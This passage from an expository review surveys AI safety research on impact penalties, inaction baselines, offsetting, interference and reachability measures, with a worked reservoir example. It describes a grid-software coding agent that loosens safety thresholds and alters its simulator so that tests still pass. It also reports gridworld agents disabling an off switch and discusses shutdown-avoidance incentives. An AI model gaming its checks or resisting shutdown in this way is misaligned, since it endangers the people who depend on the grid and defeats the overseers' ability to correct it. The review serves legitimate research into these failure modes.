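- The contemporary value is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or people's preferences. A robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm.
- The primordial value is the best expected result when a fully capable agent optimises a goal chosen without any such information. This agent may rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

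A designer sets a safety threshold between the primordial and contemporary values, at least half a standard deviation above the primordial value. Performance below the threshold counts as catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. In these cases the danger comes from competent agents, because an incompetent agent stays near the contemporary value.

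Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards few outages and good results in periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. The objective doesn't include the safety margin, and the agent uses it up just as the farm agent uses up the water. A designer could forbid this trick after finding it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

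Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the information that a safe objective needs:

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}} \cdot d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\right)$$

The left side is the number of bits that the objective $\hat r$ contains about people's true preferences $r^*$. On the right, $V^\dagger$ is the safety threshold, and $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the result of optimising an arbitrary goal. The function $d_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probabilities are, and in typical cases it grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest of these probabilities. If $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a million, the objective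 has to identify roughly a million safe outcomes, because most of them will be unattainable.

How alarming this is depends on the numbers. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.001 for $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ and a $p_{\text{att}}$ of one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, the size of a small file. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that a single outcome, such as the full future record of a company's software, might take terabytes to specify, and that a contingency plan would need millions or billions of them. They offer these sizes and counts as illustrations and didn't measure them.

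The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. But people's preferences are related, and someone who learns that the town wants water in July can guess that it wants water in August. Marklund and colleagues accept this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes with the same value. The bound then depends on how easily the agent can reach a group. They argue that reaching a group is about as hard as reaching a single outcome in it, so the bound stays large, but this assumes that similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments. The theorem is best read as a warning about agents that can reach very unusual outcomes, where people's stated preferences offer little guidance.

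A less capable agent can do better with the same objective, a result Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. They consider an agent that starts from the best uninformed policies and trades off the score it earns against how far its behaviour departs from them. However little information the designer can supply, some objective containing no more than that amount will produce an expected result better than the contemporary value, given the right degree of optimisation pressure. The only condition is that some of the starting policies may turn out better than others. Mild pressure shifts the agent towards the better ones among fairly ordinary policies, while strong pressure makes it search for the highest score anywhere, including where the score no longer matches people's preferences.

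On the farm, an agent's pump that can move only 4 units in a season has the same effect as a stated limit of 4, so the total is 80 instead of 62 although the objective hasn't changed. Choosing the right pump size, like choosing the right limit, requires knowing what the water is worth to the town. Goldilocks' Law likewise proves that a good level of pressure exists but doesn't show the designer how to find it. Marklund and colleagues add that limiting an agent's capability also limits the good it can do.

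### Holding every unmentioned attribute constant

Instead of limiting the agent in general, a designer could limit its effect on the attributes that the objective omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 2 describes the extreme version, in which the agent may only move to states that leave every unmentioned attribute exactly at its starting value. (They also study people who keep revising the proxy while the agent works.) Write $s_{\mathcal J}$ for the attributes in the proxy and $s_{\mathcal K}^{(0)}$ for the starting values of the rest, and define the proxy as

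$$\tilde U(s_{\mathcal J}) = U\big(s_{\mathcal J},\, s_{\mathcal K}^{(0)}\big)$$

In every state the agent may visit, the unmentioned attributes still have their starting values, so the proxy equals true utility and any gain in it is an equal gain for people. The proof takes one line, and the reviewer who objected to the strict-increase assumption thought the proposition "more a definition than a theorem." Still, it makes the purpose of an impact penalty clear, because it shows that an incomplete objective would be safe if the agent could not affect anything outside it.

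This is hard to turn into a method, partly because the designer would have to hold many attributes constant without knowing what they are. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge this, and note that early work on impact measures tries to avoid the problem by restricting changes to the state of the world as a whole. Neth adds that people often leave an attribute out because they can't measure it, which also makes it hard for an agent to hold it constant.

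The proxy is also hard to specify. It is people's true utility function with some of its inputs fixed, so the designer must know how people trade off all the attributes the proxy includes. Proposition 2 protects against omitted attributes, but it would not prevent the restaurant agent's mistake.

Even a perfect freeze on unmentioned attributes may leave the agent with nothing to do. If the farm agent has to leave the town's 12 units untouched, it can't pump at all, and the total stays at 72 when it could have been 80. On the platform, diversity and well-being, at 7 each, together take up 98 of the 100 units of attention, so ad revenue and engagement can't both rise above 1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the proposition doesn't establish how much utility the agent will add. When an objective and an unmentioned attribute compete for one resource, people would often want some of it moved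 from one to the other, which a strict freeze forbids.

Finally, the world changes even when the agent does nothing. Another NeurIPS reviewer gave the example of a growing tree whose height is not in the proxy. An agent required to hold that height constant would have to keep cutting the tree. The reviewer concluded that the approach works only in a static environment where the agent is the sole source of change, and that elsewhere it may be a bad idea even if it were easy to carry out. The same rule applied to the reservoir's waterline would require the agent to drain off the spring rain and stop the town from drawing water in summer.

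## With what alternative should the agent's effects be compared?

An agent that must keep the waterline where it found it is using one particular baseline, the starting state. Most work on impact measures uses that baseline or one of two others. Krakovna and colleagues define all three:

- The starting-state baseline is the state the environment was in when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the state the environment would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning.
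- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the environment would be in now if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Its earlier actions still count as having happened.

An example made up for this reference shows how far apart these can be. A reservoir holds 12 units of water and loses 3 to evaporation over a three-month season, one unit a month. The deviation measure is the difference in units of water, in either direction. An agent that pumps 4 units in the first month leaves 5 at the end of the season. That is 7 less than at the start, but only 4 less than the 9 units that would have remained if the agent had done nothing. Another agent covers the reservoir, which stops the evaporation and leaves 12 units. Its deviation is 0 from the starting state and 3 from inaction. The table gives the deviation at the end of each month:

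| Agent's behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Pumps 4 units in month one | 5, 6, 7 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 0, 0 |
| Covers the reservoir in month one | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 0 |

The starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for the evaporation, so the agent has a reason to cover the reservoir even if its task has nothing to do with water.

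The inaction baseline excludes evaporation that would have happened without the agent. However, if the penalty is applied every month, the agent is penalized three times for pumping the same 4 units, so after the first month it would gain by putting the water back. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the pumping only once. The penalty for the cover is also only 1, although the cover has saved 3 units by the end of the season.

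### A world in which nobody switched the agent on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed an early version of the inaction baseline. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna credited them with introducing the idea. They wanted even a very powerful AI with a crude goal to be safe. Such an AI, if told to filter spam, could do so by shutting down the internet. Their proposed AI would maximise the usual task score $u$ minus a weighted impact penalty $\mu R$: $U = u - \mu R$. They put an upper bound on $u$ but none on $R$, so that the AI can't make up for an enormous impact by doing the task extremely well.

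Armstrong and Levinstein compare the AI's effects with a baseline world in which it was never switched on. The comparison makes sense only if both events, the AI being switched on and it staying off, have some probability, so they imagine a start signal that travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They would also keep the AI in a sealed box so that people can't see whether it is running, because news that it was running could itself change the world.

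Physically, the two worlds will differ in almost every atom. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe a world $w$ by a long list of values $V_w$, made up of millions or billions of varied facts such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is the largest difference in probability:

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

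Suppose the only fact on the list is whether the reservoir ends the summer less than half full. If the probability of this is 10% without the agent and 90% with it, $R$ is 0.8. With billions of facts, any one combination is very unlikely with or without the agent, so the largest difference in probability could be tiny even if the agent nearly always lowers the reservoir. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum could also work, and adding up the differences would avoid this defect.

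Comparing probabilities is meant to keep the AI from being penalized for chance outcomes. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins by that one vote. The effect is large, but the AI couldn't have predicted it, so the choice of breakfast hardly changes the probability that Alice wins.

Useful effects, such as a good wheat harvest, also count as impact. Armstrong and Levinstein's simplest remedy is to leave the AI's output message out of the comparison. The penalty then blocks other routes of influence but doesn't make the message itself safe. They also warn that several low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. If nine farm agents each take one unit from a reservoir that holds nine units, they empty it, but each agent finds a difference of only one unit because it compares the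 result with a world in which the other eight still pump.

A baseline in which nobody switched the agent on differs from one in which the agent is running but idle. Without an agent, the owner would probably irrigate the wheat himself. Suppose he would pump 5 units, leaving 4 in the reservoir. Compared with that, an agent that leaves 5 has left the town one unit better off. If the baseline is instead an idle agent that the owner assumes is irrigating, nobody pumps, and the agent's pumping counts as a loss of 4 units. Armstrong and Levinstein mention the related complication that people who find that the AI failed to start will probably just try again.

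Krakovna told AXRP that doing nothing is usually well defined in toy environments but "not so well defined" in the real world. An operator could also cheat by choosing a default that favors them. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes charging software agents for risky actions, has a contract fix the default action in advance so that the operator can't see the charge first and then choose whichever default makes it smallest. This settles who chooses the default and when, but the contract could still specify a bad one.

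### Interference and offsetting on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues built two small gridworlds, in which an agent moves from square to square, to show how the choice of baseline can create bad incentives.

In the Sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Knocking it off is interference, which means resisting a change that the agent did not cause. In the Vase environment, a vase on the belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The agent can then put the vase back during the rest of the 20-step episode. This would be offsetting, which means undoing the agent's own effects to return to the baseline, and it would defeat the purpose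 of the task because the vase would break.

Krakovna and colleagues averaged their results over 20 runs. The table shows what happened with a relative reachability penalty, which counts how much harder it has become to reach other states, in the version that also counts delays in reaching them:

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent takes the sushi off the belt | Agent rescues the vase |
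| Inaction | Agent leaves the sushi alone | Agent rescues the vase, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | Agent leaves the sushi alone | Agent rescues the vase |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on Sushi and 0.98 on Vase, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired. The penalised agents that interfered or offset scored 0, so in these cases the penalty caused the bad behaviour it was supposed to prevent.

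The agent's behavior also depends on the deviation measure. A version of relative reachability that ignores delays and counts only losses did not lead to offsetting under the inaction baseline. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so this version does not penalize it, and the agent has no penalty to offset. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the starting state, passed the Sushi test by accident. The agent can never return to that state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and does not affect the agent's choices.

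These experiments are good evidence about incentives, because the environments are simple enough to isolate them. They are weaker evidence that a designer could get the same results elsewhere, because Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model of the no-op and chose each penalty weight by how well the agent scored on the designer's true preferences. A designer with an incomplete objective would not have that score.

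Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues later defined interference formally in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). There is an interference incentive if some policy scores better than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, when the task reward is zero and only the reward or penalty for side effects remains. In the reservoir example, the starting-state baseline creates this incentive because covering the water brings a penalty of 0, while doing nothing brings a total penalty of 6. The inaction baseline does not, because doing nothing has a penalty of 0, which no other policy can beat.

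Chance complicates the test. Suppose the reservoir loses 5 units in a hot summer and 1 in a mild one, and the two are equally likely. If the agent does nothing, the level at the end of summer averages 9. In a hot summer it would fall to 7, so an agent penalized for departing from the average could reduce its penalty by covering part of the reservoir. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the agent's effects should be compared with what would have happened in that particular summer without it. A simulator can replay the same summer without the agent, but they found it unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

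### Delayed effects and the open sluice

The stepwise baseline passed both conveyor-belt tests, but it can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the agent's earlier action, so the agent is never penalized for the breakage. The same problem arises with the reservoir cover, because the stepwise comparison counts only the first unit the cover saves.

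The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. The agent predicts what would follow if it took the action and then did nothing, and compares that with what would follow if it skipped the action and also did nothing afterwards. For the cover, the rollouts end at 12 and 9 units, so the penalty now counts all 3. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli compare the two predictions at a single later moment, which is easy to compute but misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later steps and give distant ones less weight.

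Even with rollouts, an agent may have no incentive to prevent harm it has set in motion. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues in 2020, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts the broken vase, so the agent is penalized when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door, because once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome.

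On the farm, the door could be a sluice gate. The agent opens it to irrigate the wheat, and if nobody closes it, the reservoir will drain overnight. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent is penalized for an empty reservoir when it opens the gate, and afterwards has no reason to close it. A deviation measure that counts changes in both directions would even penalize the agent for closing the gate, because that changes what was about to happen. The plain inaction baseline does better here because it still compares the reservoir with one whose gate was never opened.

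So people sometimes want the agent to offset its effects. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) uses the task objective to distinguish which effects should be offset. The agent should undo effects that were only a means to the task, such as the open door, and preserve those that were the task's purpose, such as the rescued vase. The stepwise baseline can't make this distinction because it removes every incentive to offset.

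Vika prefers to return to the inaction baseline and let the task reward protect the result. The agent would earn reward in every state where the vase is still off the belt, not just for removing it. Where a designer can't write such a reward, she suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward. This could work for tasks with occasional rewards. But in the reservoir example, the new baseline would start from the depleted level after each harvest, so an agent that had used too much water would no longer have a reason to put it back.

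### Difficulties that remain open

In 2021, Lindner and colleagues objected to preventing offsetting by rewarding the agent in every state where the task stays done. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough for the agent to accept harmful side effects to stay in those states. Many tasks also have no clear finished state, and an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing a task has a reason to avoid being shut down. They called offsetting "still an unsolved problem" and asked for a new baseline.

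Lindner and colleagues suggested using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would not offset the consequences of reaching its goal but could offset everything else. This sounds right for the farm, where the grain in the barn is a consequence of the harvest and the open sluice isn't. But the method requires the graph, and they could apply it only to tasks with a definite goal state.

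They also pointed out that inaction isn't always safe. If a car's controller does nothing on a motorway, the car will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed that an agent driving on a winding road wouldn't be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the default, doing nothing, would have led to a crash that spilled it anyway. An expert could write a safer default, such as following the road, but would need to write a different one for each kind of task.

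Rollouts have a similar weakness. An agent considering a jump must assume it will do nothing afterwards, so the prediction leaves out its plan for landing. Lindner and colleagues proposed rolling out the agent's current policy instead.

Finally, in a chaotic environment every action leads to a very different future, so a strong penalty stops the agent from acting at all and a weak one allows real damage. Better prediction makes this worse, because the agent can foresee more of the differences. Lindner and colleagues recommended returning to Armstrong and Levinstein's probabilities, and knew of no impact measure that used them in this way. I think this would help with chaos, but it could hide some effects. Suppose again that the reservoir loses 5 units or 1 each summer, with equal chances. An agent could cover part of the reservoir in hot summers, leaving 11 units, and pump out 4 in mild ones,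 leaving 7. The probabilities of the two levels would be the same as without the agent, even though it pumps out 4 units in half the summers on average. The difference would show up only if the weather and the water level were compared together.

Later work has not clearly solved any of these problems. Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed the baselines in *Low-impact agency* and found shortcomings in each. They suggested a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a limited period and compares it with doing nothing for that period. The agent would then have a reason to close the door on its way out, but no reason to reverse something it did long ago. Reversing an old change could cause harm because other people may have made decisions based on it. If the town has built a footpath along the lower shoreline, refilling the reservoir would flood the path. The compromise still allows bad offsetting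 within the period and misses harm that appears after it.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* still used the stepwise baseline in 2025, because that baseline penalizes each action once and never penalizes inaction. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation, which measures changes in the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Its two stated changes are to how those goals are scored and how the penalty weight is set, so neither is a new baseline. A baseline that allows good offsetting and prevents bad offsetting is hard to find in this later work.

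### Inaction and the best other use

Even without these faults, none of the three baselines would measure what economists call opportunity cost, which compares a use of water with the best other use of it. One baseline compares the outcome with the past, and the other two compare it with what would happen if the agent did nothing.

The answers agree when the water would go to its best other use without the agent's help. Suppose the town can use everything left in the reservoir, at a value of 6 per unit, and nobody has a better use for it. When the agent takes its 4 units, the town loses 24 in value. This loss is the opportunity cost, and it equals the inaction penalty if the penalty's weight is 6 per unit.

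The inaction baseline overstates the opportunity cost when nobody else needs the water the agent uses. After a wet spring, the town may need only 5 units. If the agent uses 4 of the 9 available, the town still has enough, so the opportunity cost is zero. The agent's penalty is still 24, because it leaves 4 fewer units than inaction would. With the starting-state baseline, the penalty would be 42, because it would also include the water lost to evaporation.

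An inaction baseline understates the opportunity cost when the agent itself could have put the water to a better use. Suppose the town again needs only 5 units, but a village uphill would value the other 4 at 8 each and can get them only through the agent's pump. Putting the water on the wheat then has an opportunity cost of 32, but the penalty is still 24. The penalty would also be 24 if the agent sent the water to the village, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer the village to the wheat. If the agent did nothing, the penalty would be zero, although an economist would count the village's lost benefit as a cost of leaving the pump idle.

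An agent that covers the reservoir and pumps 3 units leaves 9, as many as if it had done nothing, so its inaction penalty at the end of the season is zero. But if the cover was free and the town could have used all 12 units, the town still loses 18 because of the pumping. The agent has compensated the town only relative to a summer in which the reservoir stays uncovered.

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues deliberately chose a baseline that represents what happens by default, not an effective strategy. A bad outcome that would have happened by default isn't a side effect, because the agent didn't cause it. When a commenter asked whether the baseline should also get a value, Krakovna answered that saying what *should* happen usually takes human input for each environment, which impact measures try to avoid. That position is reasonable for an agent that mainly has to avoid breaking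 things, but less satisfactory for one that uses a shared resource. Such an agent can leave people no worse off than if it had done nothing and still waste most of the benefit they could have had from the resource.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Vanessa Kosoy's proposal to compare against the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. On the farm, the comparison would be with how well things would have gone if the owner had decided about the water each time. This comes closer to opportunity cost if the owner knows about the village, but he may not. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* also uses a reference action that the agent could take instead. It counts an individual as harmed if the reference action would have been better for them, even if that action is worse on average.

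## How do reachability and future-task penalties count lost options?

After choosing a baseline, a designer still needs a deviation measure to turn the difference between two states into a number. In the reservoir examples so far, that number was units of water. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues proposed counting the states the agent could still reach, so that a change is penalized to the extent that it closes off options.

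### From irreversibility to relative reachability

The reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ is high when the agent can get from $x$ to $y$ quickly:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get there, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. Reachability is 1 for the state the agent is already in and 0 for a state it can never reach. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. If $\gamma_r$ equals 1, delay doesn't matter, and reachability is the probability that the agent ever gets there under its best policy.

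The simplest penalty based on this is $1 - R(s_t; b_t)$, which measures how hard it has become to reach the baseline state $b_t$. Krakovna and colleagues call it unreachability. Any irreversible action raises it to its maximum of 1. In an example Krakovna and colleagues gave in 2020, breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire would receive the same penalty. An agent whose task requires one irreversible step therefore has no reason to avoid further ones.

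Relative reachability looks at every state instead of only the baseline:

$$d(s_t, b_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{y} \max\big(0,\; R(b_t; y) - R(s_t; y)\big)$$

For each state $y$, the agent compares how reachable $y$ would be from the baseline with how reachable it is now. If $y$ has become harder to reach, the difference counts as a loss. The measure is the average loss over all $K$ states.

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a room with two vases, which has four states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With both intact, the agent can reach all four. If it breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach two of the four (both intact and only the second broken), so the measure is 0.5 without discounting. If it then breaks the second vase, it has lost three states and the measure is 0.75. Unreachability would be 1 in both cases.

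Relative reachability distinguishes one broken vase from two quite well, but a drawback is that it hardly distinguishes fifty from a hundred. Each broken vase halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so the first adds 0.5 to the measure, the second 0.25 and the tenth less than 0.001.

The measure works better for a stock of water, because it rises with the amount used. Suppose a reservoir never refills and its level can be any whole number of units from 0 to 12, which makes 13 states. Each unit the agent pumps puts one more level out of reach and adds 1/13, or about 0.08, to the measure. Pumping ten units gives a total of about 0.77.

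### Why only losses count

The "max" in the formula discards gains. One reason is that people often want an agent to create options, and a penalty on every change would discourage this. It would penalize a farm agent for digging a second well, because the well makes new states reachable.

Discarding gains also keeps them from cancelling losses. Suppose the agent has broken the first vase, whereas under the baseline only the second would have been broken. Two states are reachable either way, but the agent has lost the state in which only the second vase is broken, and relative reachability counts this loss as 0.25. A penalty on lost empowerment, the measure of influence that Amodei and colleagues discussed, might not register such a swap. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. Its empowerment may not change, so it would not be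 penalized for destroying the vase.

Ignoring gains also has a drawback. Krakovna and colleagues ran a gridworld in which the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losing options disabled the switch, while agents penalized for both losses and gains left it alone. This is probably because the baseline agent gets switched off and has few options left, so disabling the switch counts as a gain, which the losses-only penalty ignores.

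### Depleting a resource and occupying it

An agent can take a resource away from other people by depleting it, so that it never comes back, or by occupying it for a while. Relative reachability treats these very differently. As an example made up for this reference, take a single target state, a full reservoir. The reservoir would be full under the baseline, so its reachability there is 1. The agent drains it, and the table shows the loss for this one state, before averaging over the others:

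| When the water returns | Loss at $\gamma_r = 0.9$ | Loss at $\gamma_r = 0.99$ | Loss at $\gamma_r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 steps | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0 |
| After 50 steps | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the water returns after five steps, the reachability of a full reservoir is $0.9^5 = 0.59$ with a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 0.41. With a discount factor of 0.99, reachability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. If the water never returns, the loss is 1 whatever the discount factor.

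So the measure counts depletion well. It counts temporary occupation poorly, because the loss depends on how long the water takes to return, not on what people needed it for in the meantime. If each step is a week, five weeks without the water in a dry August may hurt the town badly, but the loss is the same 0.05 as in a wet winter when nobody notices.

Lowering the discount factor increases the penalty for delays but shrinks the penalty for losing distant options. At 0.9, a state 50 steps away has a reachability of only 0.005. If the reservoir would have taken 50 steps to fill under the baseline, an agent that kept it from ever filling again would lose just 0.005 for that state. One discount factor can't make the penalty work well for both short delays and distant options.

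The measure is weaker still when the agent could give the resource back at any moment. Suppose the farm and the town share one pump, and the agent keeps it for 100 steps although it could hand it over in a single step. At a discount factor of 0.99, the state in which the pump is free has a reachability of 0.99, so the loss is 0.01 per step. With the inaction baseline, this adds up to a penalty of 1 over the 100 steps, compared with 100 for wrecking the pump at the start. If the town needed the pump only during those steps, keeping it and wrecking it are equally bad for the town. With the stepwise baseline, the agent gets a penalty of 0.01 only once, because after the first step the pump would stay occupied even if the agent did nothing.

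Later work on robot planning counts occupation more directly. The planner in *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) estimates how much the robot's current plan will add to the work of its future tasks. In one example, a robot's first task is to put block A on a red region, and its second is to put block B on a blue region and block C on a green one. A planner that considers only the current task clears a white block out of the way by putting it on the blue region, so the robot has to move it again before the second task. The anticipatory planner puts the white block on a white region straight away, which takes slightly more effort at first but avoids the extra move. Nothing irreversible happens in either case, so a measure of irreversibility alone would score both plans the same. The anticipatory planner scores them differently because it counts the work of clearing the blue region for the next task.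 Its problem is easier than the farm agent's, though, because its future tasks come from a known set and any delay falls on the robot itself.

### Rewarding the agent for keeping later tasks possible

Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that relative reachability had seemed intuitively right but somewhat ad hoc. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive a similar measure from the reason people mind side effects: they may want to do something else in the same place afterwards. If nobody would ever use a room again, it wouldn't matter whether a vase in it was broken.

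Their agent has a current task, and an unknown future task will start from whatever state the agent leaves behind. On top of its ordinary reward, the agent receives

$$\beta D \sum_i p_i\, R(s_t; g_i)$$

Future task $i$ is to reach a goal state $g_i$, and $p_i$ is the probability that this task comes up. $R(s_t; g_i)$ is the reachability of that goal from the current state, here computed with the agent's ordinary discount factor $\gamma$. The factor $D$ is 1 when the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ before that, as if each step had a probability of $1-\gamma$ of being the last. $\beta$ sets how much future tasks matter compared with the current one. Krakovna and colleagues give every state the same probability of being the next goal. If the only possible future task were to return to the starting state, the formula would reduce to a reward for reversibility.

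By itself, this reward encourages interference. Krakovna and colleagues show this with two states, $x_0$ and $x_1$. The agent starts in $x_0$, and doing nothing takes it to $x_1$, from which it can't return. It can instead act to stay in $x_0$, where both tasks remain possible. The agent prefers to stay whenever $p_0 > (1-\gamma)\,p_1$, where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities of a future task in $x_0$ and $x_1$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it will resist the change unless a task in $x_1$ is at least 100 times as likely as a task in $x_0$. For example, if $x_0$ is a dish of sushi and $x_1$ is an empty plate, the agent has a strong reason to keep people from eating the sushi.

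To remove this incentive, they add an imaginary reference agent, which follows the baseline policy during the current task. When the future task begins, both agents head for the same goal, each from its own state. The real agent receives the reward only when both have arrived, so whichever arrives first has to wait. In a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible result, the value of the future task is then

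$$V_i = \gamma^{\max(n,\, n')}$$

where $n$ and $n'$ are the numbers of steps the real agent and the reference agent need. $V_i$ takes the place of $R(s_t; g_i)$ in the reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, suppose the reference agent needs five steps. The value is 0.59 if the real agent also needs five, and still 0.59 if it has found a way to do it in two. If the reference agent can never reach the goal, because someone has eaten the sushi, the value is 0 whatever the real agent does. The real agent can lose value by making a task harder than it would have been by default, but it can't gain any by making it easier.

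Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the interference incentive in every deterministic environment. The larger of $n$ and $n'$ is never less than $n'$, so no policy can earn more than $\gamma^{n'}$ for a future task. An agent that follows the baseline policy is in the same state as the reference agent and earns this amount. When the current task gives no reward, an agent therefore can't do better than following the baseline policy.

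The proof also shows the connection with relative reachability. The agent can't affect $\gamma^{n'}$, and the shortfall from it, $\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{\max(n,n')}$, is the loss that relative reachability counts for that state. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the two methods create the same incentives in deterministic environments. The methods differ slightly in timing, because an agent that receives the full relative reachability penalty at every step until its task ends has an extra incentive to finish quickly, and the factor $D$ removes that incentive.

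The guarantee fails when chance affects how long a task takes. In an invented example, refilling the reservoir takes one step or five with equal probability, depending on the weather, which is drawn separately for each of the two agents. If the real agent does nothing, both finish in one step only a quarter of the time, and the expected value at a discount factor of 0.9 is 0.67. If the real agent diverts a stream so that its own refill always takes one step, both finish in one step half the time, and the expected value rises to 0.75. The real agent therefore has a reason to divert the stream, although nobody asked it to. Krakovna and colleagues left the general case open.

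### The gridworld experiments

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues compared unreachability with relative reachability in a gridworld called Box. A box stands between the agent and its goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box right, where it can still be moved. Even then, the agent can't restore the starting state, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the wrong side of it. The agent earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost one for each move.

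Scores use the same scale as in the conveyor-belt experiments, except that 0 now means the agent took the unsafe path. Agents with no penalty and agents with the unreachability penalty both scored 0. The unreachability penalty failed under all three baselines because agents received the maximum penalty for moving the box in either direction. With relative reachability, agents scored close to 1 under all three baselines, because pushing the box into a corner rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else, a much larger loss than the safe path causes. Attainable utility, a related measure that replaces states with reward functions, did about as well.

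The 2020 experiments added harder puzzles, called Soko-coin, in which two or three boxes stand between the agent and some coins. Krakovna and colleagues compared the future-task reward with a plain reward for reversibility, using an exact version and an approximate one in which a small neural network estimates how reachable each goal is. The table shows the average number of interferences per episode in the Sushi environment, and of side effects per episode in the others, over the last 1,000 training episodes. Each exact agent had 10 runs, and each approximate agent had 50.

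| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, reference agent, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no reference agent, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, reference agent, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

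Reversibility helped only in the Vase environment, where the agent could walk around a vase and reach its goal without an irreversible step. In the coin puzzles, collecting a coin is irreversible because the coin disappears, so the agent lost its reversibility reward when it collected the first one. It then pushed boxes against the walls to save time. The reference agent made a difference only in the Sushi environment, the only one where something changes without the agent acting.

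These results are stronger than the 2018 results in one respect, because the weight $\beta$ was no longer chosen based on the designer's true preferences. Krakovna and colleagues used the largest $\beta$ that still let the agent earn its full task reward, or 90% of it in the approximate version. A designer could follow that rule without knowing which side effects to look for.

The results on scale are less encouraging. The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. The approximate agent caused 0.22 side effects per box in the Box environment, 0.27 with two boxes and 0.35 with three. The layouts differ, so this isn't a clean trend, but the rising rate is a bad sign for anyone who hopes to use the method on a farm. NeurIPS reviewers raised concerns about the reliance on gridworlds, simple rewards and determinism. According to the meta-review of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues, the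 authors' response and proposed changes satisfied the reviewers. One reviewer valued the paper mainly for its conceptual analysis, which seems right.

### Equal weights for unequal states

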